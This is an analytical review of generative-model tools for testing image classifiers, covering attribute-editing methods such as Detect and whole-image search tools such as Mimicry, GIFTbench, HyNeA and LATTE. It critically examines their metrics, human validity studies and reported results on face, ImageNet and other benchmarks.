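The supplement to *Explaining in Diffusion* shows the editor failing to add a mole, a nose ring or big earlobes. A failed edit leaves the classifier's output almost unchanged, so a tester who doesn't look at the pictures could conclude that the classifier ignores nose rings.

The supplement also reports that DiffEx took 16.7 minutes to edit and rank 200 attributes, while StylEx took 30.3 minutes. In the same supplement, adding 100 DiffEx images of faces with bangs or makeup to the training data raised an age classifier's accuracy on people with bangs from 68% to 96%, and a gender classifier's accuracy on people with makeup from 91% to 95%. Since the original training set had only 1,000 photographs, 100 ordinary photographs of people with bangs might have helped as much.

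### Detect: separating relevant from spurious controls

StylEx leaves open whether an influence is legitimate. Detect, the tool that Chen and colleagues presented in January 2026, tries to settle this automatically. It searches an ordinary StyleGAN2, fine-tuned on a few thousand images of the relevant kind, and sorts the influential channels using three definitions. Let x and x′ be two images that differ only in a feature φ, and let F_t be the classifier's logit for the target class t. The feature is

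- task-relevant if label(x) ≠ label(x′) for at least one such pair
- task-irrelevant if label(x) = label(x′) for every such pair
- spurious if it is task-irrelevant and |F_t(x′) − F_t(x)| > τ for at least one such pair

For an eyeglasses detector, the presence of glasses is task-relevant and eyebrow height is not. If raising the eyebrows changes the logit by more than τ, eyebrow height is spurious.

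Detect applies the definitions in five steps.

**Screening.** Changing all 9,088 channels one by one is slow, so Detect estimates their effects from gradients. For each channel s it computes

α = ∂F_t(G(s)) / ∂s

which is the rate at which the logit changes as the channel rises. It then keeps the 15 channels with the largest α, ignoring the sign, in each coarse or middle layer, and the top five in each of the finest layers.

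Chen and colleagues compared three ways of estimating α on 50 faces. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over ten slightly altered copies of the code, took 5.8 seconds and selected channels that lowered the logit by 0.58 on average. A single gradient took 5.5 seconds and selected channels that lowered it by 0.51. The third method, changing each channel slightly and measuring the result, took 140 seconds and selected channels that lowered the logit by only 0.06, but it is the only one of the three that works without access to the classifier's internals. They chose SmoothGrad, although its lead over the single gradient is small compared with the standard deviation between images, which was about 1.3.

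**Perturbation.** Detect moves each remaining channel by a fixed step ε = 10, in the direction that should make the classifier less confident. For a classifier with a single logit y, the step is

δ = −ε × sign(α) × sign(y)

The final factor reverses the direction for negative predictions. If a face without glasses has a logit of −6, a less confident prediction would have a higher logit.

A channel counts as influential on an image if the step reduces the logit by more than 40% of its starting size. In an invented example, a face with glasses has a logit of 6 and an eyebrow edit lowers it to 3.4. The drop of 2.6 exceeds the threshold of 2.4, so the channel is influential.

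To test whether a channel is relevant, Detect gives the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking the original image, the edited image and a mask of the difference, and asks whether the eyeglasses changed. It repeats this on several images for each channel and takes a majority vote. Detect labels influential channels that don't change the eyeglasses as spurious.

For relevant channels, Detect repeats the change and adjusts its size by hill climbing, a series of small trial steps, until it finds the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The vision-language model then relabels the new image, since the old label may no longer apply.

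The threshold for influence is much lower than the threshold for an error. In the invented example, the detector still gives glasses a probability of about 0.97 after the edit, but Chen and colleagues count a large shift caused by an irrelevant feature as a robustness failure. The threshold is also relative, so if the detector is unsure about a face and gives it a logit of 0.5, a drop of just over 0.2 is enough to count as influence. A relative threshold does allow a fairer comparison between models whose logits run on different scales.

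To check the vision-language model, Chen and colleagues asked 69 people a total of 1,069 questions. The chosen model was among those that agreed best with people about whether the glasses had changed. When the question was whether an image shows glasses at all, nearly every model agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other. The paper's example prompts ask only about eyeglasses, so this check supports the division of channels into relevant and spurious, but it doesn't confirm the more specific names the paper gives the spurious channels, such as "eyebrow height".

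### Two accurate detectors with different weaknesses

Chen and colleagues applied Detect to two eyeglasses detectors, starting from 88 generated faces. One was ResNet50, a convolutional network, which processes an image through small local filters. They had trained all its layers on CelebA. The other was SWAG, a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image to one another. They had left its pretrained layers unchanged and trained only two new layers on top. ResNet50 classified 99.70% of CelebA's test images correctly, and SWAG classified 99.17% correctly.

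To compare the two models, Chen and colleagues introduced the relevance ratio, the share of a model's influential channels that are task-relevant. It was 0.65 for ResNet50 and 0.41 for SWAG, although they had chosen SWAG for its reported resistance to spurious features. The spurious features that influenced ResNet50 were frame style, eyebrow height and clothing, while those that influenced SWAG were face width, lighting and exposure. Ordinary accuracy did not reveal these differences.

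The counts behind the ratio need a closer look. They include only channels that influenced more than one image.

| | ResNet50 | SWAG |
|---|---|---|
| Channels counted | 94 | 60 |
| Relevant channels | 68 | 39 |
| Spurious channels | 36 | 56 |
| Edited images with a relevant change | 329 | 55 |
| Edited images with a spurious change | 86 | 113 |

For ResNet50, the 68 relevant and 36 spurious channels add up to 104, but only 94 channels were counted. For SWAG, the sum is 95, but only 60 were counted. A majority vote would have given each channel only one label. Most likely, the table counts a channel as relevant if the glasses changed on any of its images, and also as spurious if they stayed the same on any other. If so, 10 of ResNet50's channels and 35 of SWAG's have both labels, and only 4 of SWAG's 60 channels are purely relevant.

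A channel may well belong in both rows. For example, it could remove thin frames but only darken thick ones, so whether the label changes would depend on the face. But Chen and colleagues' definitions do not allow this, because a single pair with different labels makes a feature task-relevant. The ratio depends heavily on how one treats these channels.

| Way of counting | ResNet50 | SWAG |
|---|---|---|
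| As published, with mixed channels in both groups | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| By the definitions, with mixed channels as relevant | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| By edited images instead of channels | 0.79 | 0.33 |

ResNet50 is always ahead, but its lead ranges from 0.07 to 0.46. The smallest lead also depends on the vision-language model making no mistakes, because one wrong answer is enough to move a channel into the relevant group.

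The difference in the ratio seems to come mainly from edits to the glasses themselves, which moved ResNet50's logit more often than SWAG's. ResNet50 had six times as many relevant images as SWAG (329 against 55), while SWAG had about 1.3 times as many spurious ones (113 against 86). A low ratio could mean that a model relies on irrelevant features, or that it recognises glasses so strongly that one edit to them rarely shifts its output by 40%.

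The definition of "spurious" is broad in two ways. It requires a large shift in only one pair of images, and even the table's requirement of two images is low for 88 starting faces. A channel that matters on two faces counts as much as one that matters on 80. The definition also covers every feature that leaves the label unchanged, including frame style. A detector that gives rimless glasses lower scores has learned to recognize too narrow a range of glasses, not to rely on something unrelated to them, and the remedy would be more photographs of unusual frames.

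Chen and colleagues conclude that fully trained convolutional models tend to rely on local details, while transformers with weaker supervision rely on global ones. Comparing two models can't support such a general claim, because ResNet50 and SWAG differ in architecture, in the data they were first trained on and in how much of each was trained on CelebA. Any of these differences could explain the result, and Chen and colleagues suspect that SWAG's frozen body is the cause. A fairer test would train each architecture both ways, making four models, with several copies of each to measure how much the ratio varies by chance.

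They also tried SpRAy, an older method that clusters heat maps of the pixels behind each prediction. It suggested nine clusters, but the maps formed an almost continuous cloud, and most of them highlighted the area around the glasses. Such a map cannot show whether the classifier is responding to the glasses, the frame style or the eyebrows behind them. Detect can change these separately where StyleSpace has separate channels for them.

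### Detect compared with Mimicry

Chen and colleagues compared Detect with Mimicry, which blends whole W codes from different classes to reach the decision boundary. They used 50 starting images per task. The tasks were classifying eyeglasses and gender, detecting cars, and recognizing 78 dog breeds. For cars and dogs, they used a simplified version of Detect that skips the relevance step and tries every sensitive channel.

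In the table, lower is better except for structural similarity, where 1 means that the edited image has the same structure as the original.

| Task | Method | Runtime (seconds) | Image distance | Structural similarity | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | Detect | 1.3 | 0.084 | 0.730 | 0.035 |
| | Simplified Detect | 1.3 | 0.088 | 0.731 | 0.060 |
| | Mimicry | 96.8 | 0.250 | 0.420 | 2.996 |
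| Gender | Detect | 1.3 | 0.098 | 0.668 | 2.442 |
| | Simplified Detect | 3.8 | 0.115 | 0.714 | 0.566 |
| | Mimicry | 96.3 | 0.247 | 0.415 | 1.867 |
| Cars | Simplified Detect | 3.2 | 0.094 | 0.759 | 0.644 |
| | Mimicry | 51.0 | 0.251 | 0.332 | 0.259 |
| Dogs | Simplified Detect | 3.7 | 0.073 | 0.819 | 0.457 |
| | Mimicry | 12.3 | 0.281 | 0.157 | 0.422 |

Detect changed the images far less on every task. This confirms its control over the edits, but the result follows almost directly from the design, since changing one channel will usually alter a picture less than blending two whole codes.

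Distance to the boundary is a better measure of how well each tool finds difficult cases. Detect got much closer than Mimicry on glasses, Mimicry got closer on cars, and the difference on dogs was not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that the car detector is robust enough to need coarser changes than a single channel can make.

On gender, the full version of Detect did worse than Mimicry, while the simplified version did better. The full version uses only channels that the vision-language model marks as relevant. This works for glasses, which occupy one part of the face, but apparent gender depends on many features together, and changing one of them rarely brings an image near the decision boundary. Chen and colleagues concede that selecting relevant channels may suit local attributes better than broad ones. Lang and colleagues had the same difficulty with a cat and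 dog classifier, where even changing ten channels together flipped only a quarter of the predictions.

Detect is faster than Mimicry on faces, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. A run with SmoothGrad screening took 5.8 seconds in the earlier trial, so the 1.3 seconds in this table probably exclude screening. Including it would raise Detect's time on glasses to about 7 seconds, still far below Mimicry's 97. On dogs, it would raise the simplified version's time to 9.5 seconds, compared with 12.3.

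None of the four measures shows how many different failure modes each tool found. Fifty images on the decision boundary could have fifty different causes or all result from the same eyebrow channel. To measure breadth, Chen and colleagues would need to group each tool's failures by cause and count the groups after equal computing time. Detect's list of named channels is a starting point for this grouping, but Mimicry produces no such list.

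Skipping the relevance step is also a problem on the car task. Chen and colleagues assume that every edited image still shows a car, because the generator produces only cars. But their detector found cars in only 78.83% of a set of car photographs. The figure rose to 97.63% when they also accepted "truck", which they did because some vehicles could be either. An edit that makes a car look more like a pickup could therefore count as a failure even though the detector's answer is reasonable.

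### Retraining on the images Detect produced

Chen and colleagues also used Detect's images to repair the ResNet50 eyeglasses detector. They mixed 80% original CelebA photographs with 20% generated images and retrained only the final layer, for at most 20 passes through the data. Accuracy on held-out generated images rose from 0.935 to 1.000, while accuracy on CelebA stayed at 0.997.

The improvement is smaller than a perfect score suggests, because the detector was already right on 93.5% of those images. The test set was a random fifth of the generated images, so edits of the same face or the same channel could appear in both the training and test sets. The detector may have learned to handle the channels it had seen without becoming more robust to others. The vision-language model labeled both sets, so any consistent mistake in its labels would raise the score instead of lowering it.

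The unchanged CelebA accuracy shows that the retraining did no harm on ordinary photographs, but not that it helped. Chen and colleagues could test for a wider benefit by holding out whole channels, for example by training on eyebrow edits and testing on lighting edits. They could also rerun Detect on the repaired model to see whether the relevance ratio had risen.

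## Comparisons with generators that change the whole image

Several tools from software-testing research can find failures that single-attribute edits miss, because they let the whole image change and check only whether the classifier's prediction changes. But a large, unplanned change may also alter the correct label or ruin the picture, and even a good test doesn't identify what caused the failure.

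### How four tools change an image

Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, built Mimicry to find images near the decision boundary between two particular classes. It uses a StyleGAN that can generate any class on request. Starting from a rooster, for example, it works like this:

1. Draw a W code for a rooster and generate the picture, drawing again if the classifier gets it wrong.
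2. Look up the classifier's second most likely answer, say "hen", and draw a W code for a hen.
3. Blend the two codes, with a separate weight κ for each layer of the generator.
4. Vary the weights and keep the best sets, until the classifier finds "rooster" and "hen" about equally likely.

At each layer, the blend is

new code = κ × rooster code + (1 − κ) × hen code

Because early layers control shape and late layers control colour, the resulting image can have a rooster's outline and a hen's plumage. The search objective is to minimise |p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two classes. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05 give 0.89, while 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.11.

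GIFTbench makes less directed changes. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, designed its search to work on any latent code, so that they could compare variational autoencoders, GANs and diffusion models. (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, in *GIFTbench*, later packaged the framework with pretrained generators and a graphical interface.) The search starts with 25 slightly altered copies of one code and gives each a fitness:

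fitness = probability of the correct class − highest probability of any other class

Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 give a fitness of 0.5, and a negative fitness means that the prediction has flipped. In each round, the search keeps the ten codes with the lowest fitness and makes new ones by joining the first part of one code to the rest of another. It then adds noise to the new codes:

z′ = z + δε

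Here ε is a vector of random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, and δ is the step size, which doubles whenever a round brings no improvement. The search stops when the classifier's prediction first changes or after 250 rounds. It has no target class and does not favour changes that a person could describe.

HyNeA, by Weissl and colleagues, uses gradients in place of random variation. It leaves a pretrained diffusion model unchanged and attaches a second network, which can adjust the model's intermediate values. The connections between the two start at zero, so the second network has no effect at first. Each test then follows these steps:

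1. Generate an image and record the classifier's output.
2. Choose the wrong answer that the classifier should give.
3. Compute a loss, which is the pixel distance from the original image plus a penalty that shrinks as the classifier moves towards the chosen answer.
4. Trace the loss back through the classifier and every denoising step, and adjust the weights of the second network to reduce it.
5. Generate the image again, and repeat until the prediction flips.

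HyNeA trains the second network separately for every test, so it needs no example edits or known failures. The pixel distance discourages large changes, but the tester doesn't choose which property of the image changes.

The newest of the four tools, LATTE, dates from June 2026 and does not search at all. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, encode an image that the classifier gets right, called the seed, and an image from another class, called the anchor. LATTE moves part of the way from one code to the other:

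z′ = z(seed) + (E/10) × (z(anchor) − z(seed))

With the default setting, E = 3, the new code lies 30% of the way to the anchor. The autoencoder then replaces each part of the code with the nearest entry in a learned codebook and decodes the result into an image. The replacement helps keep the image realistic. Each anchor gives one test, so a tester can try thousands of directions from the same seed with little computation.

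| Tool | What it changes | How it chooses the change | What it needs from the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicry | W code, layer by layer | evolutionary search | probabilities |
| GIFTbench | latent code of any generator | evolutionary search with noise | probabilities |
| HyNeA | a network attached to a diffusion model | gradients | access to its internals |
| LATTE | an autoencoder's code | one fixed step towards another image | predictions |

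### What the scores measure

The simplest score is the misclassification rate:

misclassification rate = number of flipped predictions / number of tests

It takes no account of whether the correct label changed as well, so it counts flips and not failures.

Escape ratios from the HyNeA and Mimicry papers are not comparable because the papers define an escape differently. The HyNeA paper counts a test as an escape if the new prediction is neither of the two classes that the classifier ranked highest for the original image. It presents this as Mimicry's own formula, but the Mimicry paper counts a test as an escape if the original class has dropped out of the new top two. Suppose the classifier ranked "rooster" first and "hen" second for the original image. If it now ranks "ostrich" first and "rooster" second, the test is an escape only under the HyNeA paper's definition. If it ranks "hen" first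 and "ostrich" second, the test is an escape only under the Mimicry paper's definition.

For a classifier with many yes-or-no attributes, Weissl and colleagues calculate the share of the other attributes whose predictions also flipped. This is a rough measure of leakage that relies on the predictions of the classifier under test.

A low escape ratio shows that a tool controls which wrong answer the classifier gives, but it can also mean that the tool finds fewer kinds of mistakes. A tool that makes the classifier call a rooster an ostrich has found a mistake that a tool aiming only for "hen" would miss. Weißl and colleagues argue, however, that a tool that reaches every wrong answer may be producing bad images, since it is easy to change the digit 7 gradually into a 1 but hard to change it into an 8.

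To measure diversity, Weissl and colleagues pass the generated images through a pretrained network that describes each one by a list of features:

embedding diversity = average variance of the features across the images

Another common score, LPIPS, is a distance that approximates how different two images look to people, which testers average over all pairs of images. Both scores measure only visual variety, so a hundred tests of an eyeglasses detector could score well by differing in pose, hair and background, even if raised eyebrows caused every failure.

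Duan and colleagues count the distinct wrong predictions among each seed's tests, which is closer to counting failure modes. When they compare two classifiers on the same image, they similarly count the distinct pairs of conflicting answers, called confusion pairs. With K classes there are K(K − 1)/2 possible pairs, or 45 for ten classes.

These counts describe the classifier's behaviour but don't identify causes. Blur alone could produce dozens of confusion pairs, and a single pair could have several causes. For example, a classifier could mistake roosters for hens because of a small comb in some pictures and a farmyard background in others. The counts are useless for an eyeglasses detector, because each image has only one possible wrong answer. None of the four tools' studies groups failures by a describable cause, so none measures breadth directly.

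### How many flips are failures

The GIFTbench study shows that the misclassification rate can be far from the rate of real failures. Maryam and colleagues generated 100 starting images per generator for each of five tasks and discarded those that the classifier got wrong. With the larger of two step sizes, the search changed the classifier's prediction for about 97% or more of the remaining images in every case. Each image then went to two of 364 paid assessors, who said which class it showed, if any.

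The table counts the flipped images that the assessors judged valid and still in the original class. It excludes images whose validity they disagreed about, so the true numbers may be somewhat higher.

| Task | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
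| Teddy bears (ImageNet) | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| Pizzas (ImageNet) | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

The diffusion model's misclassification rate was 100% on every row, but the share of flips that were real failures ranged from 4% for house numbers to 86% for pizzas. The best generator also depended on the images. The diffusion model was worst on digits and best on photographs. (Maryam and colleagues describe its lead over the GAN on CIFAR-10 as 32-fold, but 37 against 5 is about sevenfold.)

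On house numbers, the diffusion model produced 15 real failures from 66 flips with small steps, but only 4 from 95 with large ones. Their conclusion that there is no clear evidence that larger steps harm validity or label preservation is therefore too general.

Weissl and colleagues suspect that GIFTbench's noise gradually pushes a diffusion model's codes outside the range that the model can handle. The starting code should resemble standard random noise, but repeatedly adding noise increases its variance. For a code of 16,384 numbers, an increase of about 2.6% exceeds the cut-off they use.

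Their calculation probably overstates the drift. It adds δ to the variance in each round, while GIFTbench's formula adds δ². With a step of 0.01, roughly the larger setting, 28 rounds would add 28% by their formula but only 0.28% by GIFTbench's. The codes would pass the cut-off only if the step size had doubled several times.

### HyNeA against Mimicry and GIFTbench

Weissl and colleagues compared the three tools on ten ImageNet classes, ten CelebA attributes and five kinds of object in road scenes, and ran ten tests for each. The ImageNet rows below cover three classifiers.

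| Images | Tool | Misclassification rate | Escape ratio | Structural similarity | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | HyNeA | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.179–0.190 |
| | Mimicry | 0.82–0.95 | 0.12–0.52 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.147–0.151 |
| | GIFTbench | 1.00 | 0.75–0.84 | 0.35–0.57 | 0.099–0.130 |
| CelebA | HyNeA | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.068 |
| | Mimicry | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.052 |
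| | GIFTbench | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.047 |
| Road scenes | HyNeA | 1.00 | – | 0.74 | 0.094 |
| | GIFTbench | 0.72 | – | 0.61 | 0.102 |

On ImageNet, HyNeA flipped every prediction and had an escape ratio of zero, so every flip must have gone to the classifier's second choice. This targeting is precise, but it revealed only one wrong answer per starting image. GIFTbench has no target class, so its high escape ratio doesn't mean that it missed one.

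The comparison is less fair to GIFTbench and Mimicry than it looks in the table. GIFTbench supports only two of the ten ImageNet classes, teddy bears and pizzas, so its images will naturally vary less than images of all ten. Weissl and colleagues also replaced Mimicry's objectives with HyNeA's and allowed it about 2,700 classifier evaluations per test, compared with 15,000 in Mimicry's own study.

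Mimicry's misclassification rate of 0.01 on CelebA probably has a simpler cause. Mimicry needs a second image from the target class, and Weissl and colleagues say it fails on faces because it has no such image. A tester could supply one by generating faces until the classifier detects, say, eyeglasses. In the earlier comparison with Detect, Mimicry even got closer to the decision boundary on gender than the full version of Detect did.

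HyNeA's perfect score on CelebA is harder to interpret than its score on ImageNet. Its loss rewards a changed prediction about the attribute, and one easy way to change an eyeglasses detector's prediction is to remove the eyeglasses, in which case the new prediction is correct. Weissl and colleagues say that HyNeA can make an attribute appear or disappear, as measured by the classifier under test. High structural similarity does not rule this out, since removing glasses leaves most of a face unchanged. The edits also affected other attributes. If the escape ratio of 0.11 covers all 40 of the classifier's outputs, a test flipped about four of the other 39 on average.

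Nobody checked whether the CelebA images still matched their labels, because the human study covered only ImageNet. Participants in the study rated each image's realism and said whether it still showed the original class.

| | HyNeA | Mimicry | GIFTbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original label preserved | 0.787 | 0.287 | 0.463 |
| Realism (0 to 1) | 0.750 | 0.388 | 0.438 |
| Judges unsure about the label | 2.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |

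HyNeA's lead in label preservation is large and statistically significant, but about a fifth of the judgements did not confirm the original label. The evidence is also limited, because the study had only 20 valid respondents, 11 for one set of images and 9 for the other. Their agreement was modest, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.336 (0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Each set had one image per class and tool, so GIFTbench's score is based on only four images. In GIFTbench's own study, assessors confirmed the label on 53% of the diffusion model's flipped teddy bear images and 86% of its flipped pizza images.

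Mimicry's low score is consistent with its own study, in which people recognised the original class in only 18.8% of its ImageNet images. This is partly because Mimicry aims to produce images halfway between two classes, which may have no single correct label. For handwritten digits, people recognised the original class 46.0% of the time and the target class 42.2%. Label preservation is also an incomplete measure of quality. Sinvad, an older tool that adds noise to an autoencoder's codes, scored higher than Mimicry on ImageNet, at 24.3%, but Weißl and colleagues think this is because it mostly blurs the picture, which leaves the object recognisable.

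On ImageNet, HyNeA used about 16 to 25 classifier evaluations per test, and Mimicry used roughly 2,500. Each HyNeA evaluation takes a lot of computation, however, because the method computes gradients through the whole diffusion process. An average test took 64 to 98 seconds with HyNeA and 109 to 121 with Mimicry. On CelebA, HyNeA took 221 seconds and Mimicry 52, but Mimicry rarely changed the classifier's prediction there.

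### Trading variety for validity

The comparisons above change the generator and the search at the same time. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, kept one StyleGAN for each data set and varied a single setting, called truncation. It pulls every W code towards the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

At ψ = 1 the code stays as it is, and at ψ = 0.6 it moves 40% of the way to the average. Codes near the average tend to produce more typical and realistic images, but the images also look more alike.

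For each setting, Merabishvili and colleagues searched for 25 flips by blending codes as Mimicry does. Two annotators then decided whether each flipped image was still a valid example of its original class. The adaptive setting in the table lowers ψ for each starting code only as far as needed to get a usable image.

| Images | Setting | Valid, out of 25 | Average LPIPS | Starting codes used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
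| MNIST | ψ = 1 | 11 | 0.194 | 504 |
| | ψ = 0.6 | 20 | 0.152 | 455 |
| | ψ = 0.5 | 17 | 0.143 | 448 |
| | adaptive | 15 | 0.252 | 161 |
| CIFAR-10 | ψ = 1 | 13 | 0.424 | 275 |
| | ψ = 0.6 | 17 | 0.383 | 158 |
| | ψ = 0.5 | 16 | 0.338 | 118 |
| | adaptive | 13 | 0.421 | 255 |

On MNIST, lowering ψ from 1 to 0.6 nearly doubled the number of valid failures but reduced their visual variety by about a fifth. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10, although the difference between 13 and 17 could easily be due to chance. Truncating further, to 0.5, reduced variety again without improving validity.

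On MNIST, the adaptive setting did better than no truncation on both measures, so the trade-off between them is not fixed there. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive setting made almost no difference. On a third data set, of clothing, 23 of the 25 flips were valid even without truncation, which left little room for improvement.

Merabishvili and colleagues also report a fault rate on MNIST, which rose from 2.18% without truncation to 4.39% at ψ = 0.6 and 9.31% with the adaptive setting. The figures match the number of valid failures divided by the number of starting codes, so the rate measures the tester's effort, not how often or in how many ways the classifier fails. With the adaptive setting, a tester needed about 11 starting codes per valid failure, instead of 46 without truncation.

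They also tried a search without blending, which lowers ψ until the prediction changes. On the clothing images, it found 25 valid failures from 93 starting codes, while blending without truncation found 23 from 431. The search without blending is efficient, but the tester can't choose the target class.

### More wrong answers from each image

LATTE comes closest to aiming for breadth, because it takes its anchors evenly from all the other classes. Duan and colleagues compared it with Mimicry and Sinvad on 100 seeds per classifier. They used DINOv2, a network that turns an image into a feature vector, to measure how far each test had drifted from its seed. Drift is one minus the cosine similarity between the two vectors, so 0 means they point in the same direction.

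| Classifier | Score | Sinvad | Mimicry | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 (MNIST) | flips | 322 | 2,451 | 2,982 |
| | drift | 0.135 | 0.159 | 0.112 |
| VGG16 (CIFAR-10) | flips | 684 | 4,287 | 5,513 |
| | drift | 0.124 | 0.142 | 0.103 |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | flips | 815 | 5,429 | 6,284 |
| | drift | 0.093 | 0.114 | 0.066 |

The drift figures are for the data set as a whole. LATTE flipped more predictions than Mimicry while staying closer to the seeds, and it took about a quarter of the time on ImageNet. It also produced the most distinct wrong predictions per seed on every data set. Some of this advantage in variety follows from the design, since Mimicry aims at the second most likely class and LATTE moves towards all of them. It is still an advantage for a tester who wants to know every way a picture can be misclassified.

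Duan and colleagues repeated the comparison with pairs of classifiers, counting the images on which the two disagreed. On MNIST, LATTE found 2,756 such images in 10,000 tests. CIT4DNN, a tool that systematically covers combinations of latent values, found 718, and Sinvad found 264. LATTE also covered the most confusion pairs, even when Duan and colleagues compared equal numbers of disagreements from each tool.

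The size of the effect is uncertain. For the single-classifier tests, Duan and colleagues give the number of tests both as 10,000 per seed and as 10,000 in total. The 2,982 flips would be 0.3% of the tests in the first case and 30% in the second. For another MNIST classifier, LeNet-5, they report 2,875 flips in one place and more than 4,300 in another, apparently at the same setting.

A bigger problem is that nobody checked whether the edited images kept their original labels. Moving an image towards another class can easily change what it shows, even when the drift score is small. For example, closing the gaps on the left of a 3 alters few pixels but turns it into an 8. Duan and colleagues accept that a changed prediction is not necessarily an error and treat it as a sign of instability. When they raised E from 1 to 5, flips and drift both increased, but flips began to level off at E = 3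 or 4 while drift continued to grow. Without human labels, we cannot tell how many of the additional flips were failures.

### A real trade-off, or weak generators?

HyNeA's flips were better targeted on ImageNet than those of the tools it was compared with, and its embedding diversity was higher on everything except road scenes. This suggests that more control does not always reduce diversity.

The generator explains part of the difference between tools. Maryam and colleagues kept the search the same and changed only the generator, and the number of real failures on CIFAR-10 rose from 5 with a GAN to 37 with a diffusion model. Besides its architecture, the diffusion model had the advantage of pretraining on other images, while the GAN learned only from the CIFAR-10 training set. Whatever the reason, a broad search produced far fewer invalid images of photographic subjects with a stronger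 generator.

HyNeA's own lead is harder to attribute because on ImageNet it used a newer diffusion model than GIFTbench did. The two used the same model only on the road scenes, where HyNeA flipped more predictions and changed the images less, but GIFTbench had slightly higher diversity (0.102 against 0.094). That extra diversity may not be useful, because Weissl and colleagues observed that GIFTbench mainly degraded the road scenes until the detector stopped working. Images damaged in different ways can increase diversity while showing only that the detector fails on damaged images.

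HyNeA lets a tester choose which wrong answer to aim for and limit how much the image changes overall, while Detect lets a tester change one channel and keep the others fixed. If HyNeA makes a classifier call a rooster a hen, the tester still has to compare the two pictures to find out whether the comb, the feathers, the background or several of these changed. HyNeA therefore doesn't show that a tool can search broadly and still fix in advance what changes.

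Some of the trade-off would remain even with a perfect generator, because a test that changes only the eyebrows cannot reveal a failure caused by low sun. Better generators can make a broad search more efficient by producing fewer pictures that are ruined or whose true label has changed, but they don't explain the failures it finds. To explain a failure, the tester could go back to named edits. If the rooster's comb looks smaller in the picture misclassified as a hen, the tester could shrink only the comb on other roosters and see whether the classifier calls them hens too.

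## Experiments with text-guided edits and open lists of attributes

Shrinking only a rooster's comb with a StyleGAN requires a control for comb size, which the model may not have. A text-guided editor needs only the instruction "make the comb smaller". A tester can therefore try any change they can describe, on street scenes as well as portraits, without labelled examples or a fitted latent direction. But the instruction doesn't set the exact size of the change or guarantee that the rest of the picture stays the same.

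### How words replace a direction

At each denoising step, a typical text-guided diffusion model estimates the remaining noise twice, once with the text and once without, and combines the results:

estimate = ε(no text) + w × (ε(text) − ε(no text))

The difference between the two estimates roughly corresponds to the edit direction d, and w to the step size λ. However, the model recomputes the difference at every step for every image, so a tester can't fit it once and use projection to remove another attribute, as they can with a StyleGAN direction.

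Changing one word of the text can change the whole picture. Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, reduce this problem in two stages. They first find noise from which the model can regenerate the original photograph, and adjust the "no text" input until the match is close. They then change the caption and generate the image again, reusing the original's attention maps, which record how parts of the picture relate to the words and to one another. Reusing the maps for most of the generation steps preserves the layout but blocks large changes, such as a new background. Allowing such changes requires reusing the maps for fewer steps, so more of the picture changes unintentionally.

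One model captions a photograph and a language model changes one part of the caption, so the tester doesn't have to list attributes. The change can be to the subject, another object, an adjective, the background or the medium (from photograph to sculpture, for example). On 15 ImageNet classes, editing photographs this way lowered the accuracy of four classifiers by 4.2 to 8.0 percentage points. Regenerating the photographs without an edit lowered it by at most 0.4 points, so the generator itself did little harm.

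Changed labels may explain part of the drop. Fifteen people checked 50 of the edited images and found the original label still plausible 95% of the time. A classifier that reasonably changed its answer on the other 5% could lose nearly 5 points of accuracy for that reason alone. The edits also had side effects. Changing "woman" to "lifeguard" made the person muscular and altered their apparent gender, because the editing model had learned to associate these traits with the job.

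### PromptAttack: rare combinations

*Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) uses text to search for combinations of attributes that single edits miss. Its tool, PromptAttack, generates new pictures instead of editing existing ones. The tester lists possible values for several properties, and a template turns each combination into a prompt.

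For minivans, the properties were viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 combinations. At 16 images each, a full test would need about 300,000 images. Metzen and colleagues instead chose 1,230 prompts that together include every combination of values for any three properties, which required fewer than 20,000 images. They ranked the prompts by the classifier's median probability over the 16 images, so that a few badly generated images could not determine the result.

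One classifier, ViT-B/16, almost always recognised a minivan seen from behind. Making it small or orange, or placing it in front of a forest, caused no errors, but adding snow made the classifier call 3% of the images snowplows. With all four changes together, it called 30% of 1,000 images snowplows. The separate effects may simply add up, so this result doesn't prove that the changes interact.

Metzen and colleagues argue that the generated images do show minivans, so the failure is real. They compared two other classifiers on the same images and found that VGG16 called 25% of them snowplows, while ConvNeXt-B called only 1% snowplows. They also collected 16 real photographs that matched the description, and the classifiers called between six and eight of them snowplows. The photographs confirm the failure, but ConvNeXt-B was wrong on six of them, so its 1% rate on the generated images poorly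 predicted its performance on these photographs.

PromptAttack also found that the smaller of two classifiers labelled 25% of the generated images of old African men with long hair as "ape", compared with 3% for the larger one.

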